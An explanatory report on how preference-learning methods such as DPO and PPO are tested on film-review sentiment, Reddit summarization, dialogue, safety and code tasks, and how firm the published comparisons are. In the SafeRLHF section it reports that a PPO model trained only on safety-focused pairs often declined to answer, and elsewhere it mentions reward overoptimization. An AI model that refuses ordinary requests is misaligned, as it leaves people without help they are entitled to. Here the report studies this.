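# Limits of sentiment and summarization tests for judging preference-learning algorithms

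## How are preference-learning methods tested on sentiment and summarization?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements that one output is better than another. In 2023, the usual algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler method, DPO, that doesn't use reinforcement learning. In its experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO on two small tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) then compared the two on dialogue and programming problems, and PPO did better on all of them. The small tasks may fail to reveal a real difference between the algorithms, or something else may have changed between the two sets of experiments. Telling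 which requires knowing how the tasks work and how researchers score them.

### From preferences to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and so to every whole output. Preference-learning papers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt.

The standard pipeline goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In its usual form, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example outputs with ordinary supervised learning to get the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They sample pairs of outputs from it for the same prompt and ask labelers which output in each pair is better. On these pairs they train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry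 model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers one output depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is zero, labelers are equally likely to prefer either output, and if it is 2, they prefer the higher-scoring output about 88% of the time. Finally, the developers train the policy, starting from the SFT model, to write outputs that score well.

If they maximized the score and nothing else, the policy would tend to find odd outputs that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore contains a penalty:

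$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an output, *r* the reward and π the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model, usually the SFT model, and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the reference policy's, in units called nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. At 3 nats, a typical output from the trained policy is about 20 times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

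The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy finds two outputs equally likely and one earns a reward higher by 1. With β at 1, the policy that maximizes the objective produces the better output about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to gain reward. Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β can end at quite different KL divergences from the reference, so some PPO implementations adjust β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

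PPO optimizes this objective by trial and error. It samples outputs from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the penalty, and raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. This takes a lot of memory and computation. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that PPO typically requires holding three or four models in memory at once while continually generating new text.

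### The DPO loss

DPO rests on an observation about the objective above. For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximizes it, and one can turn the formula around to express the reward in terms of that policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an output equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference policy does. Two outputs in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one compares them. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy itself where the reward model used to stand in the Bradley–Terry formula, and train it on the preference pairs directly:

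$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred output, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each pair, the loss depends on how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred output relative to the reference, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The policy is penalized when this difference is small or negative. This is the loss of an ordinary classifier that predicts which output the labeler chose.

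At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same, so both ratios are 1 and the implied guess is 50% for every pair. Suppose the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the guess rises only to about 53%. With β at 0.5, the value used there for summarization, it rises to 67%. As in the original objective, a small β means the policy must move far from the reference to fit the labels. The training step also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

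In theory, then, DPO and PPO have the same target, and their results would not differ if both reached it exactly. The experiments measure how close each method gets with finite data and imperfect optimization.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

DPO and PPO differ most in where their training text comes from. DPO in its original form is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of outputs collected before training, while PPO is an online method that learns from outputs sampled from the policy during training. Offline methods depend heavily on coverage, meaning how well the outputs in the preference data represent those the trained policy may produce. If the policy drifts toward a kind of output missing from the data, there are no preference labels to correct it. As Xu and colleagues point out, PPO can also use prompts that have no preference data, and the KL penalty then applies to the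 policy's responses to those prompts.

Older papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO in all their preference-learning experiments, so the policy always learned from its own samples. They called a run "online" if labelers kept judging new outputs during training, and "offline" if the reward model saw only judgements of the original model's outputs. On sentiment, labelers split evenly between a policy trained on 5,000 online labels and one trained on 5,000 offline labels. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the online policy in 64% of comparisons according to the paper's table and 71% according to its introduction. These experiments predate DPO, but the contrast is an early hint that the sentiment task is not very sensitive to how the preference data is collected.

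### The film-review task

The sentiment task draws on a collection of 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDb. Rafailov and colleagues set it up as follows.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from OpenAI, for one pass over a subset of the reviews. The result served as both SFT model and reference policy.
2. They took 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens as prompts, and sampled four continuations of each from the SFT model. A prompt of this length is something like "I watched this film".
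3. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is positive, scored every continuation. Four continuations make six pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher score became the preferred output. That comes to 150,000 pairs.
4. They trained DPO on the pairs. For PPO they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, and they also ran a version of PPO that received the classifier's score itself.
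5. They let each policy continue a set of test prompts, and recorded the average score from the classifier together with the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Researchers compare methods by plotting a reward-KL frontier, which shows the highest average reward a method reaches at each amount of KL divergence from the reference policy. They account for KL divergence because a policy can increase its reward by moving further from the reference. A better method gets more reward at the same KL divergence.

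The same sentiment classifier labels the preference pairs and scores the trained model's outputs. Bias in the classifier is not a concern, because the experiment defines its score as the quantity to maximize. The labels also contain no errors, and the reference policy generated every output in the preference data, so DPO's training data matches its starting point about as closely as possible. Few real applications have any of these advantages.

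The design is older than DPO and did not originally involve films. Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from a corpus of books and had it write 24 more. A classifier trained on Amazon product reviews stood in for the human labeler, always choosing the continuation it rated as more positive. They called this a "mock" task and used it to check their method before paying human labelers. Because the reward was known, they could measure how many comparisons a reward model needs. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 did nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. They could also estimate the best reward attainable at a given KL divergence, by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them, and see how far PPO fell short.

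In a second version of the task, people picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to the policy trained on the classifier in 77% of cases. The classifier's score is therefore the "true" reward in a sentiment experiment only by definition. A high score means that an algorithm maximized the classifier well, which is a fair test of an optimizer but a weaker test of whether people would like the text.

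The move to film reviews seems to have come through software. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a worked example for the company's library of reinforcement-learning tools, takes most of its settings from Ziegler and colleagues but uses IMDb reviews and an IMDb classifier. Its prompts are 2 to 8 tokens long, as in the DPO paper, and its continuations are 4 to 16 tokens. Training takes about two hours on one graphics processor, according to both this example and Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a short report on the same experiment. Other versions use longer text, such as the one in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which made the task part of a wider benchmark and has prompts of up to 64 tokens and continuations of 48. Because the set-up varies, scores on "the IMDb task" from different papers are not directly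 comparable.

### The Reddit task

Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Ziegler and colleagues used a public dataset of about 3 million such posts for an early attempt at learning summarization from human preferences. Their best policy without supervised fine-tuning copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and labelers liked the results, which worried the researchers. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and they suspected that some labelers were simply checking for copied text, which is quick to do.

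The version that became standard comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by an OpenAI team with several of the same members. The team filtered the dataset to 123,169 posts, keeping only those whose own summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, so that length would have less influence on judgements of quality. They chose Reddit posts over a more common dataset of news articles because programs that copy the first three sentences are hard to beat on news articles but do badly on Reddit posts. Labelers read a post with two summaries and chose the one that would more faithfully convey the post to somebody who could read only the summary. This time the researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons,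 about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures show that the labelers worked carefully, but also that even careful people disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs, so the labels are far noisier than those of the film-review task.

The team released 64,832 comparisons, and later researchers have mostly reused them. The summaries come from earlier policies, SFT models, the posters themselves and various baselines. Huang and colleagues counted 47 distinct pairings of these sources in the training portion. They also found summaries of up to 169 tokens, well over the filter's limit for the posters' own summaries. When Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on this data, they used a fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as their SFT model. It had produced none of the summaries, and they note that the data was collected with a different SFT model,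 trained in a similar way. Coverage is therefore less certain than in the sentiment task.

No formula gives the true quality of a summary, so researchers can't plot a frontier and instead report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a method's output to a comparison output. Here the comparison output is the summary that the poster wrote, which is rather easy to beat, as good models already do. A method that matched the posters would score 50%. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people judged the summaries, and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO won 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two outputs is better. They showed GPT-4 the post and both summaries in random order, and asked for a one-sentence comparison followed by a choice.

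### Why these two tasks

The film-review task has an exact reward and takes very little compute, while the Reddit task has judgements from real people. Stiennon and colleagues report that collecting those judgements took thousands of hours of labeling, and that training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Once the labels were public, anyone could test a new algorithm on them without hiring labelers.

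Huang and colleagues chose Reddit summaries for their reproduction of PPO because short texts make training fast, and because a bad summary usually has a fault that a reader can point to, such as an invented fact or a missing main point. They contrast this with the difficulty of judging 800 lines of generated code. The task is still used for the same reasons. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) tests a new variant of DPO on Reddit summaries and on a set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, after randomly flipping between 20% and 40% of the labels.

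## What did the first DPO experiments show, and how firmly?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO on the reviews and summaries. They had no working PPO model for dialogue, so they compared DPO with a substitute there. In their abstract, they claim that DPO controls sentiment better than PPO and gives equal or better quality in summarization and dialogue. The sentiment result is the clearest but the least informative about how people would judge a model's writing.

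### Film reviews

For the review task, Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs, varying how far the policy could move from the reference policy. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO, and the target KL divergence to 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO. They tested the policy every 100 training steps, so each run gives many points for the frontier. The 22 runs covered six methods or versions of methods, so there can have been only about one run per setting.

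DPO's frontier lay above PPO's at every KL divergence, and also above the frontier of the PPO version that received the classifier's score directly. Ordinary PPO can fail because the reward model misjudges outputs, or because training doesn't find the best policy for the reward it has. Giving PPO the true score removes the first risk. DPO learned only from which of two continuations had scored higher. The researchers tried PPO with the true score in both an off-the-shelf implementation and one of their own, which normalized the rewards and had further tuning.

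At a given KL divergence, no policy can earn more reward than the one that maximizes the objective under the true reward. PPO with the true score is trained toward that policy, so if it had reached it, DPO could at best have tied. The gap between DPO and PPO therefore reflects how far this PPO training fell short of its optimum. This is decent evidence that DPO was easier to optimize in this setting, but better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

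The sweep also included unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. Rafailov and colleagues plotted its frontier on film reviews along with the others. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries consisting mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times, and the researchers dropped the method from the remaining experiments. A method can therefore produce a usable frontier on the review task and still be useless on a slightly harder one.

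### Reddit summaries

DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model on the Reddit task, and Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their summaries at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its full distribution. PPO did best at temperature 0, where it won 57% of comparisons with the posters' own summaries and DPO won about 61%. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate fell less than PPO's, which could drop to the level of the base model.

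DPO's best win rate, 61%, was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N outputs from the SFT model. The researchers had barely tuned β, so they thought this figure might understate what DPO could do.

A lead of 4 points may be noise. How likely that is depends on the number of posts GPT-4 judged, which the paper does not give in either the main text or the appendix. It is still possible to work out how many posts the claim would need. If a method wins a share *p* of *n* comparisons, the standard error of that share is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the difference between two independent shares, the squared errors add up:

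$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times 0.39+0.57\times 0.43}{n}}\approx\frac{0.695}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed lead.

| Posts judged (assumed) | Standard error of each win rate | 95% interval for DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4.9 points | −9.6 to 17.6 points |
| 250 | about 3.1 points | −4.6 to 12.6 points |
| 500 | about 2.2 points | −2.1 to 10.1 points |
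| 1,000 | about 1.6 points | −0.3 to 8.3 points |
| 2,000 | about 1.1 points | 1.0 to 7.0 points |

On these assumptions, the interval excludes zero only with about 1,200 posts or more. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic because both methods summarized the same posts and were compared against the same summaries, so when a poster wrote a bad summary, it was easier for both to win. If the two methods' wins had a correlation of 0.5, about 580 posts would be enough. But these calculations account only for chance in which posts were in the test. Training both models again from different random seeds would also shift both win rates, by an amount that can't be estimated from the paper.

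### What people preferred, and what GPT-4 preferred

Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to judge the summaries. They drew 150 random pairs, one summary from DPO and one from PPO, and assigned two volunteers to each pair. The volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mostly from computer science. One volunteer did not respond. DPO was favoured in 58% of the 272 judgements that were not ties.

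Those judgements were not independent, because most pairs received two. Two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 51% to 65%. Independent judgements would have given a standard error of 3 points and a slightly narrower interval, about 52% to 64%. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs, which implies that only 11 people compared DPO with PPO. If their tastes differ, the real uncertainty is larger. People probably preferred DPO's summaries to those of this PPO model, but the margin could be anything from negligible to large.

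GPT-4 judged the summaries under two different prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details, and that a good summary is precise and concise. The researchers applied both prompts to three match-ups, always against PPO at temperature 0:

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4, simple prompt | Preferred by GPT-4, concise prompt |
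|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

PPO was slightly ahead of DPO with the simple prompt but slightly behind with the concise one, so the apparent winner depended on how the question was worded.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because GPT-4, given the simple prompt, favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the concise prompt generally produced win rates closer to the human ones. This is a sensible reason, but the wording changed the result by 7 points, more than DPO's 4-point lead in the main experiment, and they do not report the main experiment under the simple prompt. The simple prompt might have shifted both methods' win rates against the posters' summaries by the same amount, leaving DPO's lead intact, but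 the published figures don't show whether it would.

The researchers justify using GPT-4 as a judge by noting that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When comparing DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with individual people 70% of the time under the simple prompt and 67% under the concise one, while two people agreed 65% of the time. The prompt that put PPO ahead therefore matched individual judgements slightly better. Agreement was this low mostly because the two sets of summaries were hard to tell apart. For the summaries that PPO produced at temperature 1, which were plainly worse, all the agreement rates were between 85% and 87%. A judge that is reliable about large differences can still be unable to settle a small one, such as the difference between DPO and PPO.

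More surprisingly, people preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's in 43% of 122 judgements (95% interval roughly 34% to 52%). The interval just includes 50%, so these judgements don't quite rule out that PPO failed to improve on the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found a much clearer benefit from PPO on the same kind of task, where their PPO policy outperformed a far larger SFT model. The PPO model in the DPO paper therefore looks like a weak baseline.

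Two of the three sample PPO summaries in the DPO paper's appendix have faults typical of a policy that needs more tuning. One ends in a long row of full stops, and the other repeats the question of how to make the poster's parents happy after university. Three samples are only weak evidence that the policy was poorly tuned.

### News articles

The largest gap in win rates between DPO and PPO came on text that neither model had been trained on. Rafailov and colleagues had the two Reddit models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's reference summaries, using the concise prompt with "forum post" changed to "news article". DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, against 26% and 23% for PPO.

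The paper doesn't give the number of articles either, but a 10-point gap takes far fewer comparisons to detect than a 4-point one. About 160 articles would be enough to put it outside the 95% margin of error, so this result is probably not sampling noise. However, the experiment tested the same two trained models again. If the PPO model was poorly trained for Reddit posts, we would expect it to do badly on news too. Both models also did the task rather badly, losing to the reference summaries most of the time.

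Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence that DPO can generalize about as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on Reddit prompts without preference labels and DPO had not.

### Dialogue without PPO

For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. No suitable SFT model existed, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. They tested it on conversations with a single exchange, asking GPT-4 whether the model's response was more helpful than the preferred response in the dataset.

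For this task, the DPO researchers used a public PPO model that other developers had trained on the same conversations, rather than training their own. They found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B without any fine-tuning. In *Lecture 6* of his post-training course, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce reinforcement learning from human feedback with open software when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. He adds that it took people until about that autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO, too.

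Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO, because both methods optimize the same reward and because of their results on Reddit summaries. The fine-tuned model generated 128 responses to each query, and a reward model selected one. This was also a demanding baseline in one respect, since the gains from extra samples had levelled off by 64 to 128. DPO did about as well as this baseline or better, and was the only computationally practical method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset.

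Best-of-128, the stand-in for PPO, can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes fairly readily. Its KL divergence from that model is at most log 128 − 127/128, or about 3.9 nats. PPO, by contrast, can keep moving toward outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, for better or worse. The claim that DPO equals PPO on dialogue therefore depends on an assumption about how well PPO would have done. It is the weakest claim in the paper and also the one closest to how developers use preference learning in practice.

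GPT-4 sometimes misjudged these responses. In one example from the paper, the query was "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred response in the dataset was "11", which is wrong, but GPT-4 chose it and called it accurate.

### Limits that the researchers named

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged several gaps. They had tested models only up to 6 billion parameters, and called for work on models orders of magnitude larger. They wanted a fuller study of how DPO handles unfamiliar inputs, and asked whether it could learn from unlabeled prompts by labeling its own outputs. They saw the dialogue win rate fall slightly during training and wondered whether this was overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. They also noted that the win rates computed with GPT-4 depend on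 the wording of its prompt.

The DPO paper's list of limitations does not include the strength of the PPO baseline or the number of test prompts. Both seem at least as important as the listed limitations when judging whether DPO is as good as PPO.

### The same tests for later methods

Researchers trying to improve on DPO often kept its tests, sometimes in a smaller form. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, point out that DPO treats every preference pair alike, whether the preferred output is slightly or vastly better. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the difference inside the DPO loss. The offset grows with the gap between the two outputs' scores, so the policy has to separate the outputs further when that gap is larger. With an offset of zero, ODPO is the same as DPO.

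For the film reviews, Amini and colleagues used the same base model as the original experiment, GPT-2-large, but a different sentiment classifier. They trained on between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, compared with 150,000 originally, and tested on 256 prompts. With 5,000 pairs and β at 0.5, ODPO reached an average reward of 0.76 at a KL divergence of 0.35, and DPO reached 0.72 at 0.39. The 90% intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. Even a small experiment can distinguish two methods on this task because the classifier gives every output an exact score.

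The ODPO experiment on Reddit posts is much less precise. It used posts from only two forums, both about relationships, with about 20,000 for training and 100 for evaluation. With 100 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 points, so a win rate between 40% and 60% is consistent with two equally good methods. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Only the 62% falls outside that range. If the five results were independent, two equally good methods would produce at least one such outlier about 20% of the time.

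Amini and colleagues report that ODPO was significantly better than DPO at temperatures 0 and 0.5, based on win rates against the posters' summaries. In the direct comparison at temperature 0, ODPO's win rate was only 51%. They also cite the human study in the DPO paper to support using GPT-4 as a judge. That study collected the opinions of two dozen volunteers on one set of models, while Amini and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge different models in a different comparison.

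Experiments on C-3DPO, a 2025 variant, followed ODPO's data preparation. TDPO and SparsePO, two variants that adjust DPO's loss token by token, were also tested on the film reviews. Their developers started from the same ready-made version of GPT-2-large and scored its output with the sentiment classifier from the original DPO experiment. SparsePO's developers also used the Reddit task, with 120 test prompts and automatic measures, such as overlap with the reference summary, instead of win rates.

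The film-review experiments for ODPO, TDPO and SparsePO did not include PPO. They compared each new method with DPO and related methods, and all three papers reported a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO's. DPO had become the baseline, and these experiments did not check whether it had really beaten PPO.

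## Did the same ranking hold for dialogue, code and reasoning?

On the whole, the ranking did not hold. Two research groups compared DPO with PPO in 2024 on larger models and more practical tasks, and PPO did better in both studies. Its lead was large on competitive programming and small on most other tasks, while DPO did better on truthfulness. The programming comparison was also the one where the two methods' training data differed most. Some of the same researchers ran another comparison later that year, and PPO's lead disappeared.

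### Dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for dialogue, so they used best-of-128 sampling instead. Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same Anthropic conversations (HH-RLHF), using both to train Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The cycle can then repeat. This gives DPO some of the fresh data that PPO always has.

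They scored the responses with a public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training, and with GPT-4 on 100 random test queries. GPT-4 was given each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever the two results disagreed.

| Method | Win–tie–loss against the SFT model | Win–tie–loss against the dataset's preferred response | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
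| SFT | – | – | 0.532 |
| DPO | 53–31–16 | 55–21–24 | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 54–33–13 | 55–18–27 | 0.678 |
| PPO | 58–29–13 | 57–21–22 | 0.718 |

In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42% of queries and DPO's on 30%, with 28% ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%. With 100 queries, the 95% interval for the 12-point lead over DPO runs from about −4 to 28 points, so GPT-4's judgments alone do not settle which method is better. It would take about 190 queries for the interval around a lead of that size to exclude zero. Human judges also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45% to 29%, with four people judging each pair. This result makes chance in the judging a less likely explanation for PPO's lead, but it doesn't address chance variation in training the two models.

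Rafailov and colleagues measured dialogue quality by how often a model's response beat the preferred response in the dataset. If Xu and colleagues had used only that measure, they would have reported a near tie between DPO, at 55%, and PPO, at 57%. Comparing both methods against a fixed response hides differences between them because two responses that beat it count equally as wins, even if one is better.

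The reward-model scores show a much wider gap. PPO improved on the SFT model by 0.186, more than twice DPO's 0.079. But PPO trains a model to raise a reward model's score, and two reward models may well share some biases, such as scoring long answers too highly. PPO could therefore gain on this measure without people liking its responses any better.

The other dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They scored the trained models with the dataset developers' evaluation models. The helpfulness column below is relative to Beaver, a model those developers released. Lower harmfulness scores are better.

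| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | SFT | −2.26 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| | DPO | −2.70 | −6.38 | 93.1% |
| | Iterative DPO | −2.79 | −11.86 | 100.0% |
| | PPO | +0.66 | −10.22 | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| | DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| | PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

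All three methods made the models much safer, but only PPO also made them more helpful. However, the Llama 2 comparison is uneven. The DPO figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a model trained on filtered data, which excluded pairs where both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The PPO figures match a model trained on the full data. Every pair left after filtering rewards safety, and none rewards a useful answer. When the researchers filtered PPO's data in the same way, its helpfulness fell to −8.04, well below DPO's −2.86, and the model often declined to answer. On the full data, PPO was both safer and more helpful than DPO, so its advantage there looks real, but it evidently depends on which pairs the developers keep.

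### Programming problems

Code can be judged more objectively than dialogue because running a program against test cases shows whether it works. Xu and colleagues used competitive programming problems from APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition levels, and from the harder CodeContests. Their models were from the Code Llama family, which is specialized for code.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* generated programs. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

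$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The measure therefore rewards variety as well as accuracy. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first has a pass@5 of 41% and the second stays at 10%.

For APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. APPS contains no preference pairs, so the researchers used iterative DPO. They sampled five programs per problem from the base model and used the tests to label each as correct or incorrect. When all five were wrong, as happened for many problems, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred output. The table gives pass@5.

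| Model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Code Llama 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
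| | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size and level, but iterative DPO scored below the SFT model in all nine cases, so that training made the models worse. On the 7B model, PPO also scored slightly below SFT at every level. Comparing only the two preference-learning methods at that size would show PPO ahead by 8.5 points on introductory problems and miss that neither method improved on the SFT model.

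PPO helped more as the model got larger, and at 34B it more than doubled the SFT score on competition problems. One plausible reason is that PPO can only reinforce correct programs that the policy writes, and small models rarely write them for hard problems. This can't fully explain the trend, because PPO also didn't help the 7B model on introductory problems, even though that model already solved 30% of them within five attempts.

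On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues reported a measure called 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, a filter runs them on the example tests in the problem statement, and only 10 go on to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of those 10 passes. This resembles a contest, where entrants can check their work against the examples but have few submissions.

| Method (Code Llama 34B) | Validation set, 10@1k | Test set, 10@1k |
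|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

PPO also beat the 16.4% test score of AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, although AlphaCode did slightly better on the validation set. PPO's relative advantage over SFT was much smaller when the model had more attempts. In a separate set of CodeContests results, PPO solved 6.8% of problems within 10 attempts, more than seven times SFT's 0.9%. Within 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 21.4%, less than twice SFT's 12.0%. Much of PPO's benefit was that the model produced correct programs in fewer attempts.

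### How far the code result reaches

DPO's score of zero, the most quoted number in the study, came from a model that Xu and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect programs included with CodeContests. After one pass through this data, the model wrote many meaningless code snippets. The SFT model it started from had scored 15.2%, so a developer who monitored a validation set would have discarded the DPO model. The zero shows that training broke down in this set-up, but not how DPO would compare with PPO without the breakdown.

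PPO instead learned from programs it wrote itself, receiving a reward for each from the test cases. The comparison therefore changes the algorithm, the origin of the programs and the amount of feedback at once. Using the true reward also limits what the result implies about ordinary preference learning, where PPO has to rely on a learned and imperfect reward model. The researchers acknowledge that PPO used the true reward on code but hold that this doesn't affect their conclusions.

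Iterative DPO is the fairer opponent because test cases labeled its programs too. The remaining differences still favored PPO:

- Iterative DPO started from five programs per problem, and on hard problems its preferred output was a supplied solution that the policy might never have written. PPO learned only from its own attempts.
- The researchers trained DPO on code for one epoch, or pass through the data, because its performance had deteriorated. They trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

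A poor choice of β is unlikely to explain why DPO trailed PPO. With the 13B model on APPS, across β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, DPO's average pass@5 stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%, while PPO's stayed between 14.1% and 15.1%.

Xu and colleagues tested PPO and DPO on two collections of programming problems, using one family of models. PPO with access to test results improved the larger models, while the versions of DPO that they tried made every model worse. These results support a narrower claim than the conclusion in their conference slides that "DPO usually fails to tackle hard tasks like code generation."

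### Eleven benchmarks with shared preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They noted that earlier comparisons of the two methods had used narrow domains, true rewards or small synthetic settings. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an openly released model built on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. Both methods used the same labeled pairs, up to 60,908 per dataset, and PPO took its prompts from the same data. They tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets.

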